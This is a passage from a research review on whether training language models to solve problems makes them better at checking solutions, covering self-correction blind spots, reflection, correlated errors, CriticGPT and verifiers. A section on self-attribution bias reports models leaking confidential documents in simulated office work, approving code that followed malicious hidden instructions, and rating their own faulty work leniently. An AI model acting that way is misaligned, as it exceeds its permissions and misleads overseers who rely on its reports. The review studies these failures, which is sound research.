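| Training as a judge | Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning by the company Skywork | 40.9 → 53.4 |
| Prompt | GPT-4o asked for a bare preference, or to write its own answer first | 50.9 → 56.6 |

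The gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 is 16.6 points, so two of these differences together could account for it. Training as a judge is the hardest to rule out, because OpenAI has not disclosed the tasks it used to train its reasoning models, and those tasks may well have included judging answers. *JudgeBench* also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because it uses only questions that GPT-4o answers correctly some of the time. On a set of pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses instead, Claude's own score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

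A less clear-cut objection is that practice at solving problems may make a model a better checker by teaching it to reason at length. The checking skill would still be a byproduct of that practice. But the model would have gained a general ability to work through problems, and an ordinary model might get some of the same improvement from a prompt that asks for longer reasoning.

Lu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training because they compare base and post-trained models from the same family. Post-training made both Qwen families more useful for checking solutions from other families, especially Qwen3, which had also improved far more at solving problems. But it reduced the benefit of checking solutions from their own family. However, post-training includes more than reinforcement learning on problems. It also teaches a model to follow instructions, which a checking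 test requires.

### Can the results be reconciled?

Perhaps larger models can turn solving practice into checking skill, but small ones cannot. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, only the largest model improved, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model was the only one whose verdict score fell. The results may differ because of whose solutions the models judged. A model that re-solves a problem is likely to repeat its own mistake and approve it, but it will more often reach a different answer from another model's mistaken one. Each experiment tested only three sizes, none above 7 billion parameters, so any effect of size remains a guess.

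Longer training might also help. Chen and colleagues trained their model to solve problems over about a million attempts, and Liu and colleagues used about 800,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, made about 5.3 million. Yu and colleagues' results cast doubt on this idea, because if rewards for solving problems favour leniency, more training could make the model a more lenient checker.

Both experiments with Qwen models also used only mathematics problems with a single final answer, so training did not penalize an unjustified step if the answer was right. To debug a program that fails its tests, however, a model has to find the fault. Training on a broader mix of tasks could therefore teach more checking, but neither experiment tried it.

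The last possibility is that practice at solving helps a judge only because the judge re-solves the problem. *JudgeBench* gives some support for this, since three of four ordinary models had almost the same accuracy when solving the questions as when judging answers to them. GPT-4o, for example, scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge. The prompt makes a match more likely because it tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. The two accuracies can also differ widely within a subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding questions but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was 16 points better at judging mathematics than at solving it.

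*ProcessBench* is a stricter test because many of its solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In its hardest part, which draws on the olympiad collection Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions have a correct final answer. A checker that only compared final answers would pass those 259, so it could catch at most 500, or 66%. Even if it located the error in all 500 and passed every sound solution, its F1 score could not exceed 79.4, whereas o1-mini scored 82.4. On the problems from OlympiadBench, the same calculation gives a maximum of 86.1, and o1-mini scored 87.2.

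So o1-mini must have found some faults by reading the reasoning, unless errors in the human labels explain these narrow margins. QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o scored well below both ceilings, so their scores don't show how they checked. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1-mini was also trained to judge solutions. Its score therefore shows that a reasoning model can find such faults, but not that training on solving problems taught it to.

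### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would start from base models with published training data, in several sizes, the largest well above 7 billion parameters. Researchers would reward them only for solving problems and save copies throughout a run several times longer than Chen and colleagues'. They would train some models on mathematics alone and others on a mix that included code and puzzles, and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. They would also train another model of each size on judging, to show how much improvement was possible.

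All the copies would judge the same solutions, written by models outside the experiment. Each copy would get the same worked examples in its prompt and the same limit on reasoning length. The researchers would report false acceptances and false rejections separately, since a single accuracy score can hide a model becoming more lenient. *ProcessBench* already contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, enough to measure the share a model catches to within about four percentage points either way if that share is near 50%.

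If training a model only to solve problems raised its catch rate on those solutions without raising false alarms, the model would have gained a checking skill beyond re-solving the problem. Comparing model sizes, checkpoints and task mixes would then show what that gain depends on. If only the models trained to judge solutions improved, the checking skill of released reasoning models would have to come from some part of their training other than solving problems.

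## Do models catch other models' errors better than their own?

Ordinary chat models catch other models' errors better than their own, often by a wide margin, partly because they seldom question text in their own part of a conversation. Reasoning models mostly lack that weakness. But any model may make the same mistakes as the solver it is checking, which makes it less likely to notice them.

These two handicaps need separate tests. If a model misses an error because of where the text appears, moving the text elsewhere should be enough for the model to catch it, but moving it won't help if the model holds the false belief that produced the error. A model's score on its own solutions mixes the two effects, and its score on another model's solutions may reflect neither, so the two experiments with solving-only training are hard to compare.

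### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) isolated the effect of an error's position by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." In Tsui's illustration, the model corrected the error in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the error, it ended its turn without correcting it.

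The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that a model loses when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the three question sets, where accuracy means reaching the right final answer despite the error.

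| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School word problems with planted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The gap also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% for four models on logic puzzles and on tracking objects as they change places. Qwen3-14B got 99.6% of the tracking problems right when the error was in the user's message, but 9.6% when the error was in the model's own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

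Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but did not use it. Because every item contains an error, the benchmark cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Reasoning models had blind spots near zero, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without extended reasoning, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with extended reasoning. The same network produced all three results, so the difference comes from whether it starts to check.

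Tsui traces the blind spot to the example responses that chat models learn from. In five common collections, at least three quarters of the responses contain no correcting word such as "wait" or "however". In OpenThoughts3, which reasoning models generated, the median response contains 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, almost none of them mathematical, cut its blind spot on the three mathematical sets by 76%. On word problems, most of the reduction came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own turn, where its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The rest came from it getting worse at correcting users' errors, where its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

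A model can lose the blind spot without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its blind spot ranged from −5% to 11% on the three sets. Reinforcement learning may still have produced the habit of correcting its own errors in DeepSeek-R1.

### Do visible checks change the answer?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers called the emergence of reflection in its reasoning an "aha moment", as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts. Later studies measured how often such passages produce a useful result.

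In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark each point where a solution reached a possible answer, and counted the text from one such answer to the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

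The 2% figure understates how well the checks work, because a right first answer leaves nothing to correct. If a model's first answers are right 75% of the time and its final answers 78%, it has corrected a net 12% of its wrong answers by reflecting on them. That is still a low rate for a checker, but the count leaves out checks made before the first answer, when a model would normally catch mistakes in intermediate steps.

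Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers. Models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Training on traces full of checks therefore made the models better at solving problems but barely taught them to correct themselves.

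*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), a smaller analysis of DeepSeek-R1, reports that the model's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all through changes to formatting.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses are more accurate when they include reflection. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection may still have helped, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

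According to the same paper, the longer responses that often accompany reports of reflection may also be partly due to the formula in the original version of GRPO. It divides each attempt's contribution to the update by the attempt's length. A wrong attempt of 8,000 tokens is therefore penalised one eighth as much per token as one of 1,000 tokens, which favours long wrong answers.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

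Several studies have found reflection in models before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found reflection in only 0.6% of responses from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they gave it the reasoning of a fine-tuned model up to the point where that model had written "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. These rates measure how often the model starts to reflect, and are only weak evidence of whether it finds the error.

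*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested correction directly by giving 40 checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models, saved during pretraining, chains of reasoning with planted errors, followed by "Wait,". The six tasks covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, the model recovered from at least one planted error, and accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining. In 154 combinations, the model recovered from at least one of its own errors.

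That difference is poor evidence that models are worse at correcting themselves, because the set of their own errors was harder by design. It contained only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. A combination also needed only one success to count. The results show that pretraining can teach some correction, but not that it makes a model a dependable checker.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that did not use the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one resulting model wrote "wait" more than once in 20,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, the word became common during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Reasoning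 traces in the training data probably also explain why Lu and colleagues found such phrases far more often in Qwen3's outputs than in Qwen2.5's.

Reinforcement learning can make the word "wait" a more accurate sign that a model has noticed an error. Kou and colleagues had OLMo-3 continue partial solutions, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. After training, these rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. The word's balanced accuracy as an indicator of an error rose from about 64% to 74%.

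This improvement in OLMo-3 is a byproduct of training that rewarded only final answers. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' small models accepted more of their own wrong steps after similar training. False alarms may matter less for OLMo-3, since an unnecessary "wait" adds a few sentences to its output, whereas the small models could run out of attempts. But the gain comes from a single training run and covers only arithmetic slips. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the signal barely changed.

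Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait" from a model's solutions. Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to open sentences with "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions written that way. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model no longer used the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Opening sentences with "Wait" had probably never helped the model find errors, so training did not reinforce it.

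### Checkers that resemble the solver

Using a different model as the checker avoids the problem of position, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on a leaderboard whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

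This agreement corresponds to c in the earlier model of checking by solving again, where c is the chance that the checker's and solver's wrong answers match. A checker that solves 70% of problems, independently of the solver, rejects 82% of wrong answers when c is 0.6 and 90% when c is one third.

More capable models make more similar errors. In the comparison of 71 models, having the same developer added about 2 points to a pair's agreement on errors. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement was 13.5 points higher, at about 74%. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two strong models that both give the true answer would both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues that found the same trend with a different measure.

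The researchers then used the answers of leading models as answer keys for grading the rest. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. These judges only compared answers, so one that also read the reasoning might avoid some of these mistakes.

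Agreement can be even higher in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, because the vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the best one. Still, adding more checkers does not guarantee that an error will be caught.

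### When a model grades its own work

A judge may also rate work more highly because the work is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that judges favoured text they found predictable, which includes their own. A strong model's preference for its own work can be justified if that work really is better. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues kept the work the same and changed only how they presented it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

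In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for bugs in real software projects and rated how likely each was to be correct. The projects' tests determined which fixes worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a working fix gets a higher rating than a faulty one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 saw its fix in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 was asked for the rating later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. In those last two conditions, ratings rose most for faulty fixes.

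Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect on its ratings. In a test with insecure code, naming the model itself or another model as the author typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Models were more lenient when they had produced the work earlier in the conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

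Claude Sonnet 4, rating GPT-5's fixes, kept an AUROC of 0.99 even when the fixes appeared in its own turn. This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, in which models failed to correct errors they had not written once those errors were in their own turn. However, Tsui let the models continue without asking them to check anything, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. A direct request may be enough to make a model examine text it would otherwise leave alone, though it may still be somewhat lenient towards work it actually wrote.

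A checker can look reliable when developers test it on stored examples from other models, yet be lenient with its own output in use. Running the check in a new conversation removes most of this bias, but doesn't help with mistakes the model would make again.

### Not seeing an error and not reporting it

A model that misses an error may be unable to recognise it, may not have checked for it, or may have recognised it without saying so. The success of "Wait" suggests that ordinary models often don't check. Tsui found further evidence in Llama-3.1-8B. He measured how the model's internal activity differed when the same error appeared in its own turn and in the user's message, then shifted the activity towards the user-message pattern. On word problems with the error in the model's own turn, this raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

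Tests with planted errors overstate how much of models' failure to correct themselves is due to where the error appears. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and put them in a user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They might have corrected more if the message had asked them to check for errors, but they probably could not recognise many of the errors they missed.

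There is much less evidence that models recognise errors and don't report them. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents. Khullar and colleagues found cases where it rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the documents. It could therefore recognise the danger, but may not have done so when it gave the lower rating. The researchers think the bias is unlikely to come from deliberate scheming.

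To detect this kind of silence, researchers would need to know whether the model had internally represented the error when it gave the lenient verdict. Zhu and colleagues found that a model's internal activity just before it writes "wait" differs from its activity at similar points where it continues without reflecting. This difference predicts reflection, but reflection can follow a sound step as well as a faulty one, so a useful test would need a signal that tracks the error itself. Researchers could then check whether that signal was present when the model reported no error.

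## What did CriticGPT show about critics trained on human ratings?

OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT showed that training on human ratings can improve a model's critiques of code, at least when the raters already know where a bug is. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, so much of CriticGPT's advantage over them did not come from that training. The evidence that the skill carried over beyond code is suggestive but weak.

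### Critiques of summaries

CriticGPT grew out of an OpenAI project on model-written critiques of summaries, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game. By imitating human examples, a single network learned to write summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise summaries.

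People who see a list of complaints may accept some that are wrong. To test for this, the researchers asked the people who had written deliberately misleading summaries to judge the critiques that readers submitted. They considered a similar share valid whether readers had the model's help (71%) or not (73%). The help raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96, though most of the additional flaws were minor.

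Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability. The more capable models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Only the more capable models could use critiques to improve their summaries. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks that a program could grade, such as adding six-digit numbers. They saw no strong reason to treat the improvement with scale as a general law, and did not know whether it would persist after reinforcement learning. Even their best model's critiques were much less helpful than human-written ones.

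The project also lacked a reliable standard for judging correctness. Two people comparing the same critiques agreed only about 75% of the time, and a misleading critique of a good summary could look just like a sound critique of a poor one.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, turned to computer code, where it is easier to establish whether a reported problem is real, and added reinforcement learning. They took programming questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data and trained a model from the GPT-4 family in three steps:

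1. A contractor edited an answer to plant a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They also scored whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial or invented complaints.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall rankings and trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

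In one example, a function should return a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changes it so that it returns the same empty list repeated n times. The output looks the same at first, but adding an item to any of the lists now adds it to all of them.

The contractors could consult a critic while they worked. The researchers asked them to plant bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, although the researchers did not strictly enforce the rule. The totals and average lengths in the paper imply that contractors wrote about 7,300 bug descriptions.

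After training, the researchers added a search for better critiques. A CriticGPT critique is a series of comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code. The search makes the critic begin with a quotation and samples four versions of what follows. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another quotation to each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

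reward model score + λ × number of quoted sections

λ is the amount each comment adds to a critique's total score. Suppose one candidate has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 1.0. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the search picks the shorter critique. With λ at 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.5, so it picks the longer one. OpenAI could therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious by changing λ, without retraining it. In the main experiments, critiques had about four comments on average.

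### Why the contractors planted bugs

A planted bug provides ground truth because the person who planted it knows what is wrong without relying on any critic. With ordinary code, a rater may be unable to verify an obscure claim about a software library, or may prefer a critique for its style. If every critique misses a serious bug, the rater may miss it too. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so a critic learns little from them about finding one.

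Raters agreed more often about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about any of its other qualities. They also agreed more often about which critique they preferred overall when they could refer to a description of a known bug.

To test how much this mattered, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters produced a poor reward model. More ratings might have reduced the problem, and GPT-4 graded this experiment in place of people. At the scale OpenAI tried, human ratings worked well only when the raters already knew about some of the bugs.

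The raters' answer key covered only the planted bug. If a critique caught that bug and added three other complaints, the rater had to judge those complaints without the key. The training signal was therefore more reliable for missed bugs than for false alarms.

### Catches and false alarms

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs kept out of training and on natural bugs, which were real ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had noticed. The natural bugs were easier for people to find, since a person had already found each one. The planted bugs were more severe on average.

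Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Critiques compared | Bugs | Share of comparisons won by the first |
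|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person | Natural | 62.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT and a person alone | Natural | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| CriticGPT and a person | Planted | Over 80% |

These results measure preferences, and raters may prefer a critique for its style. The count of planted bugs is firmer evidence, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely outperform the models.

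ChatGPT also caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors, although OpenAI had only prompted it to write critiques and had not trained it to do so. Outperforming the contractors therefore did not require human ratings of critiques. ChatGPT's ability must have come from pretraining or from its general training as an assistant. The experiment cannot separate the two, so it does not establish that reinforcement learning produced the skill as a byproduct.

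The critic training added to that ability. McAleese and colleagues estimate that it improved bug catching about as much as using 30 times more pretraining compute would have. They also compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer to CriticGPT's in length and set-up. Even without the search, CriticGPT caught more of the natural bugs than this version, and a larger share of its complaints were correct.

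Without the search, CriticGPT could be less thorough on natural bugs than the full version of ChatGPT. Training on planted bugs had taught it to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. The full version of ChatGPT had also received more training. The search made CriticGPT more thorough by favouring longer critiques.

Longer critiques are more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT, but both models did so much more often than people. In one test, CriticGPT reviewed an encryption function and objected to how the code imported a standard library and to a missing integrity check. The researchers note that at least one of its complaints about the function was invented.

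People who started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it raised fewer false alarms than the model alone, but more than people alone. They often deleted comments but less often added any, which would explain why they filtered out false alarms without becoming more thorough than the model. For a given level of thoroughness, these teams of people and model raised fewer false alarms than the model could at any setting. However, raters did not clearly prefer the teams' critiques to the model's. The teams beat unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons and CriticGPT alone did so in 62.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

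A later experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found a way for people to improve on an AI fact-checker's accuracy. The AI and human raters checked sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people decided only the cases where the AI was unsure and saw its search results and quoted evidence. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped.

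A critic that catches more bugs does not necessarily help people judge code better. In an experiment with difficult competition problems, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors one program that passed its tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. Critiques from an early critic, used without the search, did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find difficult pairs, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each program, and it could not spot the bugs.

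CriticGPT's results also complicate the 2022 finding that models can detect flaws they do not explain. The researchers trained classifiers to tell code with planted bugs from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model trained only to classify code can therefore miss a bug that a related model can find and describe.

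### Did the skill carry over beyond code?

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, second raters who saw no critiques marked down only 6% of flawless-rated answers to a similar degree.

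Second raters marked down 6% of all the answers they saw, whereas the 24% is a share of only the answers in which CriticGPT had flagged a problem, so the two figures don't show that CriticGPT quadrupled the number of bad answers found. Out of 1,000 answers rated flawless, second raters would mark down 60. Reviewers would confirm problems in the same number if CriticGPT flagged 250 of the answers, and in 120 if it flagged 500.

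CriticGPT's choice of which answers to flag may still be useful, since reviewers who check only those answers would find more problems per hour. But CriticGPT might have flagged long or difficult answers more often, and these are more likely to contain errors. Reviewers could then have found errors in a high share of the flagged answers even if CriticGPT's specific complaints were often wrong.

Seeing the critique may also have changed the reviewers' judgement. If CriticGPT's objections carried no information, reviewers would still have marked down 6% of the answers, and to reach 24% they would have had to accept a mistaken or trivial complaint about 19% of the rest (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.19 ≈ 0.24). That is a high rate, but a lower one could still explain part of the gap. However, a critique may also help a reviewer see a real error that second raters missed, which is its purpose.

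Jain and colleagues measured this kind of persuasion directly. Their raters checked 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Without help, the raters were right about 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. When they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Showing them only the search results and evidence raised their accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. A critique is closer to the version with reasoning and a verdict. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems the critic had invented.

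Showing some reviewers the same selected answers without the critiques would show how much of the gap came from selection. Adding critiques that experts knew to be false would show how easily critiques persuaded reviewers. Without such controls, the 24% is best read as a rough sign that CriticGPT found some real errors outside code. About three quarters of its objections did not lead to a confirmed substantial problem.

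The test offers some evidence that a critic can work outside its main training task, but little evidence that training on code improved CriticGPT's critiques of other work. McAleese and colleagues report the 24% only for CriticGPT, and prompted ChatGPT might have done as well. The reward model had also learned from general ChatGPT ratings, so CriticGPT's training signal did not come purely from critiques of code.

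### Which limits later work has addressed

OpenAI's researchers listed several limits, including that the answers in their training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens and that they did not test bugs spread across many lines or files. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that can search a whole code repository and run programs in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment.

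McAleese and colleagues also did not know how many false alarms were worth accepting to catch another bug. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the answer depends on who receives the critique. An oversensitive checker is acceptable when it scores a model during training, but developers will stop using a reviewer that often wastes their time.

CriticGPT also wrote only one round of critique, which may be weaker than an exchange in which a critic has to defend its claims. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested critiques of critiques and reports that they helped in experiments with people. Results were less encouraging in experiments with models alone, and the paper recommends training models to identify critical errors instead of adding up the judgements they are reviewing.

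A critic's score on planted bugs can be too high or too low, depending on how the bugs were planted. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 42 chip designs, each with one real bug from a code-writing model and one inserted by changing a single operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) but the inserted one in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). In the CriticGPT study, planted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones because contractors had deliberately made them subtle.

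McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant more natural bugs, which has turned out to be difficult. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found that a model given a plain prompt tends to plant superficial one-line bugs. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model both to plant bugs and to repair them. They rewarded it for planting bugs that it could repair in only some attempts. The bugs became harder but less realistic, and the model at first got better at repairing human-written bugs, then got worse.

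Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing 900 realistic bugs into the repair training and rewarding the model for planting bugs that resembled them. The average repair rate was 7 points higher than with the original method. The experiment measured repairs rather than critiques, but a critic trained on increasingly artificial bugs could have the same problem.

Another option is to collect mistakes that models make by accident. *BugPilot* (2025) asked software agents to add features to existing programs and kept the changes that unintentionally broke the tests. These bugs were more efficient training data than deliberately inserted ones. Looking realistic may not make a bug good training data. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience could tell model-written bugs from real ones only 55% of the time, but that test didn't measure what a critic learns from them.

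Training on inserted errors can fail even when they closely match a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on about 100,000 incorrect steps in multiplication problems. The inserted errors covered nearly all the kinds the model made by itself, yet the training failed to teach it to correct them. This result may not fully apply to CriticGPT, which learned to critique a separate answer rather than correct its own work.

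The most important gap is that OpenAI did not test whether critics lead to better models. CriticGPT was meant to help people give more accurate ratings, which would then be used to train a better ChatGPT. A full test was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They warned that it might not, because a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own into the ratings.

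Later studies have tested trained models, but with different kinds of help:

- *ExecuCritic* (2026) trained a code-writing model together with a critic and compared it with one trained on test results alone. On 250 programming problems, the model trained with a critic left fewer bugs in all seven categories, including 28% fewer runtime exceptions. Test results kept the critic accurate, with no human raters.
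- *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used critiques from a weaker model to train a stronger one. It kept a critique only if it was relevant and the stronger model reached a correct answer after reading it, so the method needs a way to check answers.
- *EnGRICH* (2026) used critiques written by people to train generative reward models, which write out an assessment before scoring. Models trained against these rewards improved, but here people helped the AI judge, whereas CriticGPT was meant to help people.

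None of these experiments replaces the one that OpenAI could not afford, in which people would rate the same answers with and without a critic's help, and researchers would train one model on each set of ratings and compare the errors in the two models' work.

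## What do verifiers learn from problems with known answers?

When a problem has a known answer, a program can label solutions as right or wrong, and developers can train a verifier on those labels without paying raters. Verifiers trained this way have become good at judging solutions to mathematics problems, and they keep much of that skill on problems harder than those in their training. These experiments can show whether the skill transfers to new problems, but nearly all of them test this on problems that also have known answers.

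### Verifiers that write out their checks

Most early verifiers for mathematics were classifiers that read a solution and output an estimated probability that it was right, without writing any reasoning. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced GenRM, a verifier from Google DeepMind that gives its verdict in words. They trained it by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, without reinforcement learning.

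In the simplest version, the model reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes":

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

In the fuller version, the model writes a step-by-step check before it answers. Any one check may contain mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 checks and averaged the probabilities. Newer verifiers still use probabilities and repeated checks. In its reinforcement learning experiments with a robot, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) asks for a rating on a 20-point scale, averages the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, and repeats the check three times.

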